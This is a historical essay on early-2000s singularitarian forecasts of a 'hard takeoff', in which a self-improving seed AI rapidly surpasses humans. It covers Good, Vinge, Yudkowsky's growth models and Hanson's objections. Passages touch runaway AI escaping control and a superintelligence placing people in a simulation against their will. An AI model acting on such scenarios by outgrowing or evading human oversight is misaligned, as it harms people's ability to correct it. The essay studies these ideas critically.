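# Hard takeoff and near-term singularity expectations among early-2000s singularitarians

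## The singularitarians and what they expected

The singularitarians were a loose group of programmers, writers and amateur futurists who, around 2000, expected people to create greater-than-human intelligence within years or decades. They called this event the Singularity and wanted to help it happen safely. Most of them knew each other through two mailing lists, Extropians and SL4, and in July 2000 some of them set up a non-profit, the Singularity Institute, to build such an intelligence themselves. Many expected the change to be abrupt, with a program going from roughly human ability to something far beyond it in weeks, days or even hours.

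That forecast consists of five claims. The first is that a program can understand and rewrite its own design, and that each improvement makes it better at finding the next. The second is that computing power will not hold the process back. The third is that a mind well ahead of human beings can quickly turn its intelligence into physical power, probably through nanotechnology, meaning machinery that builds objects molecule by molecule. The fourth is that a small team can write the program that starts all this, and the fifth is that somebody will do it within years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute's research fellow, made the second and third claims in a single paragraph of *Re: making microsingularities* (2001). He wrote that the Internet of May 2001 already had enough computing power for a smarter-than-human mind, and that on a slightly optimistic view such a mind could have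 nanotechnology within days. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) wanted the work finished by 2010 and preferably by 2005, though he called this a deadline and not the most likely outcome.

These claims are independent. Someone could accept that a program could improve itself but doubt that a small team could build it, or predict that takeoff would take only an afternoon but not happen until 2080.

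### Good's intelligence explosion

The claim about self-improvement goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". Good called this an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

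In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) already expected an "explosion" once a good enough machine began designing its successor. He thought it might end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race.

The argument is short and works mostly by definition, since a machine that beats every human at everything also beats them at machine design. The parts that need evidence are how to build such a machine and how large and quick each later improvement would be. In the famous passage, Good did not say how fast the improvements would come. His wording would fit a line of ever better machines that each took ten years to design and build. He did think the designers would need to understand the human brain, human thought, or both. Only about four of the paper's fifty-odd pages cover ultraintelligent machines and their value. Most of the rest presents a theory of how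 assemblies of neurons carry meaning and memory.

He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century. No one had done so when the century ended, five months after the Singularity Institute opened.

### Vinge's singularity

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, gave the singularity its name and its urgency. In an essay for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) listed four ways superhuman intelligence might arrive: computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people, large networks that "wake up" along with their users, links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human mind. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

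His case for speed rests on a comparison with evolution. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests changes in the real world. Humans can try out possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and the lower animals. They would also work on creating even more intelligent machines, in even less time, and the result would be "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control".

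That is a reason to expect acceleration, but it gives no figure for how fast. The essay mentions a takeoff lasting hours only in a parenthesis, where Vinge noted that the novelist Greg Bear had pictured the major changes happening in a matter of hours. When Vinge asked himself what the world would look like a month or two afterwards, or a day or two, he answered that he had only analogies. The essay's very short timescale therefore came from fiction, and anyone who wanted to argue for a takeoff of hours rather than decades had to supply the mechanism.

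Vinge thought that speed alone might not amount to much. He called a human-like mind on a faster clock "weak superhumanity", and doubted that a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight. "Strong superhumanity" would be a better kind of mind, though he admitted it was hard to say what that would be like. He also described how the singularity could fail to happen. If single neurons do far more computing than most people supposed, the hardware of 1992 might have fallen short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the design work that further progress required.

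Vinge's essay also argued that no government could stop the process, since every advance in automation brings such an advantage that a ban merely lets someone else have it first. He thought people could still choose the initial conditions, where small actions could have large effects. This is close to the singularitarians' own programme, which was to get there early and get it right because the event was coming anyway. Vinge also judged that amplifying human intelligence was very likely an easier road than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. The singularitarians, or at least Yudkowsky, mostly left this argument aside. In *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* (September 1998), Yudkowsky replied in effect that surgical enhancement needs years of lead time and must begin in infancy to be truly effective. He expected the Singularity to come from AI.

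### The lists, the institute and the people

The Extropians list was a general forum for transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, credited it with "a continuous sheen of futurism" but passed on complaints that it said too little about what to do now, had no members with the resources to do it, and carried too many poor posts. His remedy was a restricted list for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity "as fast as possible". He hoped to attract Internet tycoons, because he thought singularitarians were better supplied with brains than with money. The charter excluded debate on whether the Singularity was desirable in principle.

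SL4, which Yudkowsky also founded, was the more important successor. The name stands for "shock level 4", his label for the most startling class of future technology. According to *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a former subscriber's memoir, SL4 split off from Extropians so that people could talk coherently about such technology. The list had moderators, and Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called it a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, with a preference for advanced topics over the basics.

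The Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave part of this circle a formal organization. By June 2001 it had published Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a long treatment of how to make a self-improving AI benevolent. Mark Plus coined the word "singularitarian" in 1991 for anyone who believed in the concept of a Singularity, and Yudkowsky redefined it in 2000 to mean an activist who tries to bring one about.

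Yudkowsky is the main speaker in this history. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, debated with him on SL4 about what kinds of self-modification a program might attempt. Robin Hanson, an economist, and Hal Finney, a programmer, posted on Extropians, where Hanson pressed everyone to say exactly what they were predicting and why. Eugen Leitl, another Extropians regular, did his own AI work and had little patience for Yudkowsky's. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was less involved in these discussions, but reached a wider public by arguing that technology as a whole advances exponentially.

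### Seed AI, takeoff, hard and soft

The word "Singularity" needs care, partly because of how Kurzweil used it. In *Re: What is the singularity?*, Yudkowsky (2001) reposted a letter he had written to *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, objecting to a columnist who had used the word for the fast pace of change and the steep graphs of processing power. Vinge had used it for the point at which minds greater than human appear and human forecasts stop working. In Vinge's sense, the Singularity is an event with a cause. It could happen while technology in general was advancing slowly, and a steep graph is no evidence that it is near.

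This group expected a seed AI to cause the singularity. In *Re: TRANSHUMANIST DEFINITIONS*, a glossary sent to the Extropians list, Yudkowsky (2001) defines a seed AI as one designed for recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement is followed by another round at the higher level of intelligence. The builders need only reach "some bounded level of intelligence", after which the program can go on improving its own source code without limit. Good's argument starts with a machine more intelligent than any human, whereas Yudkowsky's plan had described a seed AI as "initially dumber than human". Starting lower makes the project look far more feasible, but it gives up the step in Good's argument that was true by definition, because a program dumber than its designers might not be good at designing AI.

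Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. Yudkowsky gave two slightly different definitions of hard takeoff within five months. Yudkowsky (2001) wrote on SL4 in August, in *Milestones for GISAI*, that in a hard takeoff the AI climbs a curve of self-improvement that needs no significant further human input and does not halt until it has passed human intelligence by a significant margin. He added that the term does not refer to the moment when the program first modifies its own code, and he thought the climb would likely begin before the AI equaled a human. The December glossary defined it by duration instead, as a Singularity "over the course of hours or weeks rather than months or decades". An AI that improved itself unaided for five years would meet only the first definition. This report uses the August definition because it describes the mechanism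 in more detail, with hours to weeks as the duration believers usually had in mind.

A soft takeoff takes years or decades, which gives people and institutions time to respond. The definition of a hard takeoff has since widened. LessWrong's *AI takeoff*, an entry from the online community that grew partly out of SL4, includes takeoffs lasting minutes, days or months, so it covers a three-month takeoff, which the 2001 glossary did not count as hard.

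The term "hard takeoff" was already in use in September 1998, when Vinge joined a debate on the Extropians list. In the selection of posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he divided the possibilities into a hard takeoff, a soft takeoff, and no singularity or none that anyone could recognise. He saw a high possibility of a hard takeoff through AI. When he jokingly placed bets on specific scenarios, he ranked a very hard takeoff from finely distributed computer systems first. He ranked second the chance that nothing happens because programmers never learn to manage complexity. He ranked two scenarios equally further down the list. One was the amplification of human intelligence, and the other was a merging of people and their machines into something like one large organism, which he expected to be gentle.

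### The surviving record

Almost everything known about these expectations comes from archived posts, essays on personal and institute websites, and participants' memories. The posts are the best source because they are dated and the people who wrote them could not revise them in hindsight. However, the SL4 copy of the August 2001 post has links to intelligence.org, an address the Singularity Institute adopted only years later, so somebody must have changed the links by the time software regenerated that archive in 2013. The archives also have gaps, partly because members of the 1999 list had to treat any message not marked public as semi-confidential. In addition, a newcomer who plainly doubted the whole idea was less likely to get a hearing on a moderated list that preferred not to go over the basics than on Extropians.

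Yudkowsky's essays are difficult to use as evidence because he kept changing his mind. *The Plan to Singularity* survives on a mirror site under a notice, which he added after the institute's founding, that much of it is obsolete. The text calls for an open-source project and a whole AI industry, while the notice refers to a private research team. He later disowned everything he had written up to 2001, including most of these essays. They are still good evidence of what he thought in a given month, but not a reliable guide to his views two years later.

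Recollections convey the atmosphere but little else. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* names Finney, Goertzel, Hanson and the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler as big names of the period, but the author is unsure who was on the list.

The record also over-represents the people who wrote most, who tended to have the most dramatic forecasts. In September 2000 a contributor to Extropians complained of this in *Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin*, accusing Yudkowsky of "constantly pelting the list" with redundant descriptions of the Sysop, his imagined superintelligence that would run the world as an administrator runs a computer. Yudkowsky replied that he was getting sick of the man's attitude and addressed him as "'gene", which suggests the critic was Leitl. One irritated reader's complaint is weak evidence, but the imbalance he describes is plausible. Less dramatic estimates also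 circulated. In the same month Molloy (2000), in *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal*, posted a text that put the Singularity 10 to 140 years away, depending on which expert one asked.

Yudkowsky did not speak for everyone, either. When he dismissed the idea of a slow Singularity as silly in May 2001, he attributed that opinion to "a significant faction". Hanson had complained in the 1998 debate that plenty of people expected a sudden upheaval, but hardly any two of them agreed on what it would be or why to expect it. Members could also lose track of who believed what. In April 2002 one of them described the hardest takeoff he knew of, in which an AI writes its own final software in the last few minutes and then moves everybody into a simulation so smoothly that nobody notices. He thought "Eliezer et al" favoured this scenario. In *Re: singularity logic loop*, Yudkowsky (2002) answered that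 a real superintelligence could do it, but that he knew of only one person, Michael Anissimov, who had talked about doing it to people against their will, and that Anissimov might have since reconsidered.

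## The self-improvement loop of a seed AI

Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to start out less intelligent than its programmers and become far more intelligent than them, mostly through its own work. He gave two accounts of how this could happen fast. In one, AIs design faster computers and then think faster by running on them. The accompanying calculation still gives four years. In the other, a program rewrites its own software and needs no new hardware. This could in principle take only an afternoon, but nothing in the account determines how long the process takes.

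### Doubling the speed of computers

The hardware account assumes that computing speed doubles every two years. In *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, Yudkowsky (2001) asked "what happens when computer-based AIs are doing the research". Papworth (2005) quoted his answer in the blog post *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*. He reasoned that speed doubles every two years because people work on it, so it doubles every two years of work. If AIs do the work, it doubles every two subjective years, meaning two years as the AIs experience them. An AI running at double speed gets through two subjective years in one calendar year.

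The clock starts when AIs reach human equivalence. The first doubling takes 24 months, the second 12, the third 6, the fourth 3 and the fifth 1.5, at which point Yudkowsky simply wrote "Singularity". The series has infinitely many terms but a finite sum:

24 + 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 / (1 − ½) = 48 months

After n doublings the AIs think 2ⁿ times as fast as they did at the start, and 48/2ⁿ months remain. After six doublings they think 64 times as fast, with about three weeks left. After eleven they think 2,048 times as fast, with about 17 hours left. The remaining time is measured in hours only at the very end, almost four years after the AIs equalled people and almost two years after they surpassed them. This is therefore a soft takeoff, because it lasts years.

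Even the four-year figure depends on the generous assumptions that each doubling takes the same two subjective years of thought, however advanced chip design already is, and that nothing but thinking takes time. If building and installing each new generation of machines took a fixed three months, ten doublings would take about 78 months instead of 48, and every later doubling would still take at least three months. The AIs in this scenario also get faster without becoming cleverer, which Vinge had called weak superhumanity.

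Yudkowsky later returned to the link between faster computers and faster chip research in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, where he imagined chip engineers suddenly getting much better computers. He guessed that the doubling time would fall from 18 months to about 17, rather than to 1.8, because computing power is not what limits their research. This is compatible with the doubling series, but only because the researchers in that series themselves run on the new chips. AIs that merely helped human engineers would hardly change the schedule.

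### Growth that continues or stalls

A program that rewrites its own code can improve itself without a chip factory, and it can use each improvement as soon as the new version runs. Yudkowsky had relied on this in September 1998, when Hanson asked him on the Extropians list where his estimates of superfast growth came from. He replied that a seed AI's path would be "a series of sharp snaps and bottlenecks". In his view, each gain in intelligence would either make the program efficient enough to produce the next gain or fail to, and progress would be slow and steady only while people intervened or added computing power.

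He thought nothing in nature worked this way. Evolution improved human beings, so in his notation "A" was optimized by "B". If people took control of their own genes, the chain would be longer, with "A" optimized by "B" optimized by "A". In a seed AI, "C" is optimized by "C", so whatever makes the program better also makes it better at improving programs.

Yudkowsky (1998) explained this at more length in *Singularity Analysis*, a reply to the philosopher Max More, who had no doubt that human-level AI would come but doubted that it would lead straight to something drastically more intelligent. Yudkowsky described the process with three quantities. Power is the computing power available to the program. Efficiency is how much intelligence the program gets from a given amount of power. Intelligence depends on both and also raises efficiency, because a more intelligent program can optimize its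 own code better. In the short run, power is constant or has a ceiling, even if that ceiling is the whole Internet, so the program has to improve by becoming more efficient.

The crucial quantity is how much efficiency the program gains from a small increase in intelligence, which Yudkowsky wrote as the derivative de/di. When it is close to zero, the program has hit a bottleneck. At what he called the "Transcend Point", each gain in intelligence raises efficiency enough to produce another gain that is as large or larger, or at least large enough to keep the process going. At the higher "Singularity Point", the AI is intelligent enough to increase its power as well, by improving circuits or helping to develop nanotechnology.

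A ratio makes the difference easier to see. The numbers here are an illustration and do not come from Yudkowsky. Let r be the size of one gain divided by the size of the gain before it. If one point of intelligence buys 0.3 points of efficiency, and one point of efficiency buys 3 points of intelligence, then r is 0.9. Starting from a first gain of 1, the total adds up as follows:

| r | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 50 rounds | Limit |
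|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 50 | none |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | 1,164 | none |

Yudkowsky told Hanson that the process was "inherently unbalanced", and the table supports this for values of r on either side of 1. After 50 rounds, the program with r at 1.1 has gained more than a hundred times as much as the one at 0.9. After ten rounds, it has gained only about two and a half times as much, so someone watching the early stages might not realize how different the two cases are.

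By definition, growth either sustains itself or doesn't, but this gives no reason to expect a real program's r to be above 1, or to stay there. If r drifts down from 1.1 to 0.8 as the program uses up its easy improvements, which was roughly Hanson's worry, growth will slow and stop. If r stays at 0.9, the program's total gain will level off at ten times its first gain, an outcome between an immediate stall and an explosion.

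Yudkowsky expected r to vary. He argued in *Singularity Analysis* that a program that doesn't understand its own architecture can only make its existing parts run better, while one that does can design new abilities or a better AI. He therefore expected a long stall at the architectural stage, followed by a breakthrough after which the AI would "go all the way", though he called the claim that this would be the last bottleneck "just a guess". He had been equally frank about his evidence in his reply to Hanson, where he wrote, "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work". He was referring to a long design document, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, and had no running program to measure.

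Yudkowsky also took seriously More's hypothesis that the AI would get stuck at the human level. Humans are all about equally intelligent on the scale that matters here, so perhaps any mind would get stuck there. Yudkowsky admitted that, put this way, the hypothesis "begins to sound almost inevitable". He answered that genes and a low-level growth process wire the brain, and neither becomes more capable when the person does. The human plateau is therefore weak evidence about a program that can rewrite its own design. This seems right to me as far as it goes, but it only removes one reason to expect a stall and doesn't give a reason to expect continued improvement.

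A more efficient program might stall for longer at the human level, because it would have less waste to remove. If the programmers' design was so wasteful that even a crude mind needed a hundred times the computing power of a human brain, an AI that learned to match the brain's efficiency could run at its old level of intelligence on 1% of the machine and use the other 99% to improve further. If the programmers were very good and the AI reached human ability on a tenth of the brain's power, it might stay at that level for years while hardware doubled two or three more times. In 1998 Yudkowsky put the upper limit for such a pause at ten years, though he expected the AI to stall early, then rise rapidly from below the human level to above it.

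### How long one round takes

The ratio r has no unit of time. *Why AI may not foom*, a later critique, makes this objection to a comparison between self-improving AI and Enrico Fermi's first nuclear reactor. The reactor's chain reaction dies out at a multiplication factor of 0.9994 and grows at 1.0006, so a tiny change in the factor makes an enormous difference. But neutron activity in Fermi's experiment doubled every two minutes because each generation of neutrons follows the last very quickly. That speed is a property of uranium and doesn't indicate how quickly one improvement to a program follows another.

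The objection is sound. If each gain is 1.1 times the one before (r = 1.1), a program needs 49 rounds for its total gain to reach a thousand times its first gain. That takes about eight hours at ten minutes per round, most of a year at a week per round, and four years at a month per round. The rounds may also get shorter as the program improves. If the first takes a day and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before, then any number of rounds will take less than ten days in total. A hard takeoff therefore needs gains that don't shrink and rounds that are short to begin with or soon become so.

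Yudkowsky based his case for short rounds of self-improvement on the differences between brains and computers. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while the chips of the time could carry out billions of steps in sequence. In *Singularity Analysis* he imagined the chess champion Garry Kasparov joined to Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat him. This combined player could wonder about a move and check a million positions in a fraction of a second. A human-level AI would combine thought and calculation in the same way, so it would be well past human ability from the start.

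Yudkowsky (2002) was more careful in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a paper he wrote for a volume that Goertzel was co-editing. He conceded that the brain, with its hundred trillion connections working in parallel, had far more raw computing power than any existing supercomputer, and that an AI might have to use some of its speed to imitate that parallelism. Even then, he wrote, the AI's simple, routine thinking might run orders of magnitude faster than its more demanding thinking. With enough hardware or optimization, even its full intelligence might run substantially faster than human deliberation. That is some reason to expect short rounds of self-improvement when the AI is tidying up code, but less reason to expect them when it is redesigning its architecture, which is hardly routine and was the step he thought mattered most. Each round also has to test whether the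 new version is better, which may take longer than making the changes.

### Can a program improve itself before it equals its programmers?

Good's argument does not cover a seed AI, which starts out less capable than its designers, so Yudkowsky needed another reason to think it could improve itself. In *Levels of Organization* he pointed to optimizing compilers, which turn a programmer's code into efficient machine instructions. Compilers have no general intelligence, yet programmers leave most low-level optimization to them because they are fast and do not get bored. An AI with the same advantages might do more ambitious work on its own code well before it matched human intelligence.

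Yudkowsky thought people were bad at programming because they have no sense for perceiving code, so they work like a blind painter placing one dot at a time. An AI could have what he called a codic modality, a sense that perceives the structure of code as directly as the visual system perceives shapes. Someone would first have to invent this sense. If human programmers mastered the general design of sensory systems, he thought, the AI might beat them at programming while remaining behind them in most other respects.

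His argument about an AI that does reach the human level was simpler. Once people have written such an AI, it would be "biological chauvinism" to insist that it could never learn to improve its own source code. This is a persuasive argument that the AI could improve itself, but it gives less reason to expect fast improvement, since one AI with the ability of one programmer would not automatically match the team that built it.

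### From billiard balls to takeoff

The most concrete plan for reaching that point is in Yudkowsky's SL4 post of 5 August 2001. First the parts of the program work separately, then together to produce one "choreographed" thought, whose course the programmers have planned in advance. Next the programmers write a concept such as "three billiard balls" by hand, then "three", then "number". Later they delete a concept and put the AI in a simple model world where that concept would be useful, to see whether it forms the concept again unaided. Yudkowsky guessed that they could teach the AI tic-tac-toe somewhere along the way. Throughout, simple rules for improving other rules run in the background, as in Eurisko, an earlier program that modified its own rules.

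He grouped the whole project into three stages:

1. The programmers work towards general intelligence. The AI modifies itself, but unintelligently.
2. The AI applies its general intelligence to its own design and comes to understand it. It then moves from Flare, the programming language planned for the project, into machine code that it writes itself.
3. The AI's skills rise to human levels, especially its skills in design, or it acquires more hardware, or both, until it reaches the Singularity.

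Once the AI moved into machine code, the programmers' work would look more like teaching. They would tell the AI what they knew or answer its questions. Yudkowsky expected the third stage to go faster than the other two, even if it took more human effort in total, because explaining an idea is quicker than programming it.

A hard takeoff, as Yudkowsky defined it in the same post, can start only once the AI no longer depends on its teachers. He gave three answers about when this might happen, each for a different purpose. A cautious forecaster should assume that human-style intelligence arrives in the third stage, after a great deal of work. Someone designing safety measures should assume that takeoff might start in the second stage or even the first. His own guess was that takeoff would start after the AI had human-style intelligence but well before it equaled a human. By "human-style" he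 seems to have meant the same general kind of thinking as a human's, at a lower level of ability.

Yudkowsky believed he knew how to build enough components for a hard takeoff, but he didn't know which of them were necessary. An AI has advantages that people lack, so it might take off without some component that human intelligence requires. He therefore couldn't rule out a takeoff before he had built all the components, though this uncertainty wasn't evidence that an early takeoff was likely.

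Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* described a safeguard called "controlled ascent", which saves the program's state and halts it if improvement suddenly accelerates. Even a primitive self-improving AI could have this feature. A young AI could also have a built-in rule to slow down and ask for directions if it found itself in a hard takeoff.

### Weak and strong self-improvement

In a February 2002 post on SL4, Goertzel distinguished three kinds of self-modification. In the first, a human brain changes what it knows and how it learns, but its low-level machinery stays the same. In the second, a brain would add new neurotransmitters or alter how its neurons conduct signals. In the third, it would rebuild itself molecule by molecule out of quite different parts. Yudkowsky replied on 27 February that the first kind was weak self-improvement, or simply learning, and the other two were strong.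 He quoted a passage that also appears, in slightly different words, in *Levels of Organization*.

A weakly self-improving process has a growing store of content and an improver outside the store that stays about the same. In human culture, for example, knowledge makes it easier to acquire more knowledge, but the brains acquiring it have hardly changed. Similarly, in the evolution of early humans, new traits opened the way for further traits while natural selection stayed the same. Yudkowsky described both processes as roughly exponential. In a strongly self-improving process, additions to the store also improve the improver.

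A simple model, again only an illustration, shows why he thought the difference mattered. Let K be the stock of knowledge or useful design, growing at the rate dK/dt = cK. In a weak process, c is constant and K grows exponentially. In a strong process, c depends on K. If c = aK, so that the improver gets better in proportion to the stock, then dK/dt = aK², and the solution K = K₀ / (1 − aK₀t) becomes infinite at the finite time t = 1/(aK₀). A real process would run into some limit first, but until then it would outpace any exponential. While K is small, c is small too, and K barely grows.

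Yudkowsky concluded that the roughly exponential growth in human history sets neither a minimum nor a maximum for the growth of a seed AI. Early on, the AI is a very weak improver, so its growth may be slower than exponential. Later it may be a very powerful improver, and its growth may be faster. He did not show that late growth would be faster than exponential, so this claim is more modest than the one he had made to Hanson. He had also changed his account of history since 1998, when he described evolution as long periods of stability with sudden leaps, such as the rise of the Cro-Magnons, and argued from this that a process with feedback would be even more abrupt. By 2002 he described the same history as roughly exponential and considered it a poor guide to seed AI.

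In *Levels of Organization*, Yudkowsky denied that a project could start with an unintelligent core and rely on exponential growth to make it intelligent. He called recursive self-improvement a consequence of seed AI and "not a cheap way to achieve AI". He had assumed in *Creating Friendly AI* that open-ended growth might begin without general intelligence, but he meant this as a precaution for designers, not a forecast.

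He divided the AI's self-improvement into four epochs. In the first, it applies a fixed set of routines, like a compiler, and stops when they have nothing left to do. In the second, it can search for improvements, but exponentially more computing power yields only a linear return. In the third, it can always see many possible improvements, though most are minor and only the programmers can make it intelligent enough to see new kinds. In the fourth, its own changes sometimes make it intelligent enough to see new kinds.

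A separate scale measures how the work is divided between the AI and its programmers. At first, the AI has no noticeable effect on the programmers' productivity. It then improves a handful of components, and later takes over a significant share of the labour while people still supply nearly all the creativity. In the last epoch listed, it makes the same sorts of improvements as the programmers, but they are still better at it or have more time.

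Yudkowsky acknowledged that both lists stop before takeoff. They leave out open-ended self-improvement, where the AI makes every improvement it can see and so becomes intelligent enough to see new ones. This is the same idea as the earlier Transcend Point, and it corresponds to r at 1 or above in the illustration. He remarked that AI researchers generally treated talk of human equivalence and beyond as taboo. He gave no durations for the epochs he described.

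The distinction between weak and strong self-improvement also drew an objection on SL4. In July 2006 a correspondent suggested that one could leave a mind's top level fixed, add more powerful levels beneath it, and presumably get an equally powerful intelligence. Yudkowsky questioned whether evolved minds have a top level at all, since the human brain has several centres of gravity, including the limbic system, the prefrontal cortex and the cerebellum. That may be true of brains, but it doesn't answer the suggestion for designed minds. If a fixed improver could get just as far, rewriting the improver would not be essential to reaching superintelligence, although it might still affect how long that took.

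### Where "hours" and "days" appear

When Yudkowsky mentioned days in May 2001, he meant the time a finished superhuman mind would need to acquire nanotechnology. The glossary of his *Creating Friendly AI*, dated 15 June 2001, gives a timescale for the takeoff itself. It defines a hard takeoff as the passage from prehuman or human-equivalent intelligence to "strong transhumanity or superintelligence over the course of days or hours". The entry refers readers to his longer work on seed AI for the reasoning.

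A table of assumptions in the same document also contrasts "Slow takeoff; months or years to transhumanity" with "Hard takeoff; weeks or hours to superintelligence". Yudkowsky labelled the slow version conservative for futurism and the fast one conservative for Friendly AI. He explained the difference using the example of a toll bridge. Someone forecasting its revenue should assume half the expected traffic, while the engineer should assume ten times as much, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. Taken alone, then, "weeks or hours" is a condition the design should withstand, and it would be a mistake to quote it as a prediction.

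A few pages later, though, he did predict an "ultrarapid takeoff", partly because it was the cautious assumption and had the highest stakes, but also because he thought it was "actually the most likely scenario". By default, he assumed that a single seed AI would become superintelligent and acquire nanotechnology as fast as physical conditions allow. This argument relies on the maximum speed of self-improvement. To show that the maximum was also the likely speed, he would have needed to show that no bottleneck of the kind he had described in 1998 would slow the AI down.

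The figures also varied. The June glossary gave days or hours, the June table gave weeks or hours, and by December the figure was hours or weeks. A three-week takeoff lasts about 500 times as long as a one-hour takeoff, a large difference for people hoping to notice what was happening and respond. Nothing in the mechanism favoured either end of the range.

Yudkowsky expected the approach to takeoff to be slower than the takeoff itself. In another message from the spring of 2001, he guessed that software would be the main constraint. He thought an AI good enough to take off using the whole Internet would arrive a month or two before one that could take off on the fastest supercomputer, and that another month or two of work would produce one that could take off on whatever machine its programmers had used to develop it.

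## Objections to fast self-improvement, and the replies

Hanson was the most persistent early critic of Yudkowsky's self-improvement loop. In 1998 he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea of a singularity, and 13 did. He wrote in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the singularity usually ranged too widely for anyone to examine one topic properly. Vinge, the commenters and other interested people then debated the idea on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September.

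Hanson thought the central issue was timing. He wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that superhuman AIs might exist some time in the next billion years. The radical claim, in his view, was that they would appear within a few decades and transform the world a few years later. Yudkowsky's claim was more radical still, because he thought the self-improvement loop might run in hours.

On 8 September, Hanson asked Yudkowsky what his growth estimates were based on and offered human history as his own analogy. He argued that people are vastly more intelligent than their ancestors of a hundred thousand years ago, if intelligence means what a six-year-old means by it, which is how much someone knows and can do. Much of that gain was in social organization, he said, though measured individual intelligence had also risen dramatically. He drew three lessons: people make the easy improvements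 first, whole societies improve together, and most progress is the sum of many small steps.

### The easy gains go first

A more intelligent program is better at making any given improvement. But the improvements also get harder, because anyone looking for them starts with the large, easy ones. Hanson thought these two effects had counteracted each other throughout human history. A seed AI working alone would therefore need "a very long stream of easy big win improvements", and he saw no reason to expect one.

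This objection accepts the feedback that Yudkowsky described and gives a reason why it might fade.

Yudkowsky replied the same day that he fully agreed with Hanson about human genetic evolution, but only for the past 50,000 years. Over longer periods he saw sudden leaps, such as the rise of the Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe. He thought each breakthrough made a new set of big improvements possible, and that slow optimization followed until the next one. He expected a seed AI to stall for a long time, then find the right breakthrough and rise as the Cro-Magnons had, except that it would also be improving itself.

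He conceded a good deal here, because if easy gains run out between breakthroughs, a hard takeoff depends on the AI reaching each breakthrough before it gets stuck. His examples don't show that it would. The rise of modern humans may have been sudden compared with the millions of years before it, but it still took many generations.

Yudkowsky offered better evidence when he remarked that writing, the printing press and every other technological aid to intelligence had sharply shortened the timescale of progress. These are at least cases of feedback, but thousands of years passed between writing and printing, and centuries between printing and the computer. They support acceleration but provide little evidence about whether a takeoff could happen in hours.

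He also argued that positive feedback makes even smooth processes sharp. Damien Sullivan, another participant in the 1998 discussion, pointed out that the computer industry already had such a loop. Engineers use one generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next, and probably couldn't design modern chips without their predecessors. Sullivan expected this to continue as computers took over more of the work, but saw no reason for growth that had so far been exponential to become explosive. Compound interest is also a form of positive feedback, and savings that earn it grow quite smoothly.

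### One mind and a whole economy

Hanson argued that the whole world economy improves together, while no single creature improves itself very far. Yudkowsky answered with his contrast between evolution and a seed AI that improves itself. A few days later he similarly contrasted pure AI, which he called a "one-step cycle", with human enhancement, "a two-stage cycle" in which people improve a technology that then improves people.

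Fewer stages probably mean less delay, but Yudkowsky had mainly explained who would install a lone AI's improvements, and Hanson was asking where they would come from. A programmer in 1998 relied on chips, compilers, ideas and test results that many other people had produced. An isolated AI would have to reproduce that work or manage without it. Reading everything people had already published would give it a large head start, but it would have to make any further discoveries itself or wait for other people to make them.

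Hanson also allowed that an AI could modify parts of its own design more easily than people can modify themselves. But he argued that economic growth already includes this kind of gain, since societies slowly accumulate easier ways to change themselves. Easier self-modification might therefore be another ordinary source of growth, no more likely than others to make growth explosive.

Hanson also thought change could be fast. In a paper from the same month, which he summarised on the web page *The Economics of Science Fiction*, he described economic history as a sequence of exponential modes. In the current mode, the world economy doubles about every 15 years. He thought that within the next 50 years or so it might move to a mode in which it doubles in anything from one month to four years. An economy that doubled every month would be about 4,000 times as large after a year. But it would grow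 by only about 2% a day, so people would see the change coming, which they wouldn't if one machine took off over a weekend.

Hanson's own forecast faced a similar objection. In October 2004 a member of the successor list extropy-chat, in a message headed *Robin Hanson*, quoted an essay in which Hanson had concluded that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even very widely useful technologies, such as the computer. The writer asked how some new computer technology could then push the economy into a much faster mode of growth. If slow absorption counts against Yudkowsky, it also counts against Hanson's monthly doubling time, unless the new technology can avoid the delay, for example by replacing the people who would otherwise have to learn to use it.

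### Many small improvements

Hanson thought that large, easy improvements were very rare and that most growth came from accumulating small ones. He said that people trying to write AI programs had learned similar lessons. Yudkowsky described the field as "a few big wins in a vast wasteland of useless failures". He counted the speech-understanding program HEARSAY II, David Marr's work on vision, neural nets, the analogy-making program Copycat, and Eurisko among the big wins. He made an exception for fields like voice recognition, where he thought the principles were right and progress was slow only for lack of computing power.

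Neither Yudkowsky nor his critic counted anything, so both were relying on impressions. Yudkowsky's list is also biased towards his side, because people remember breakthroughs and forget the many small repairs that made them work.

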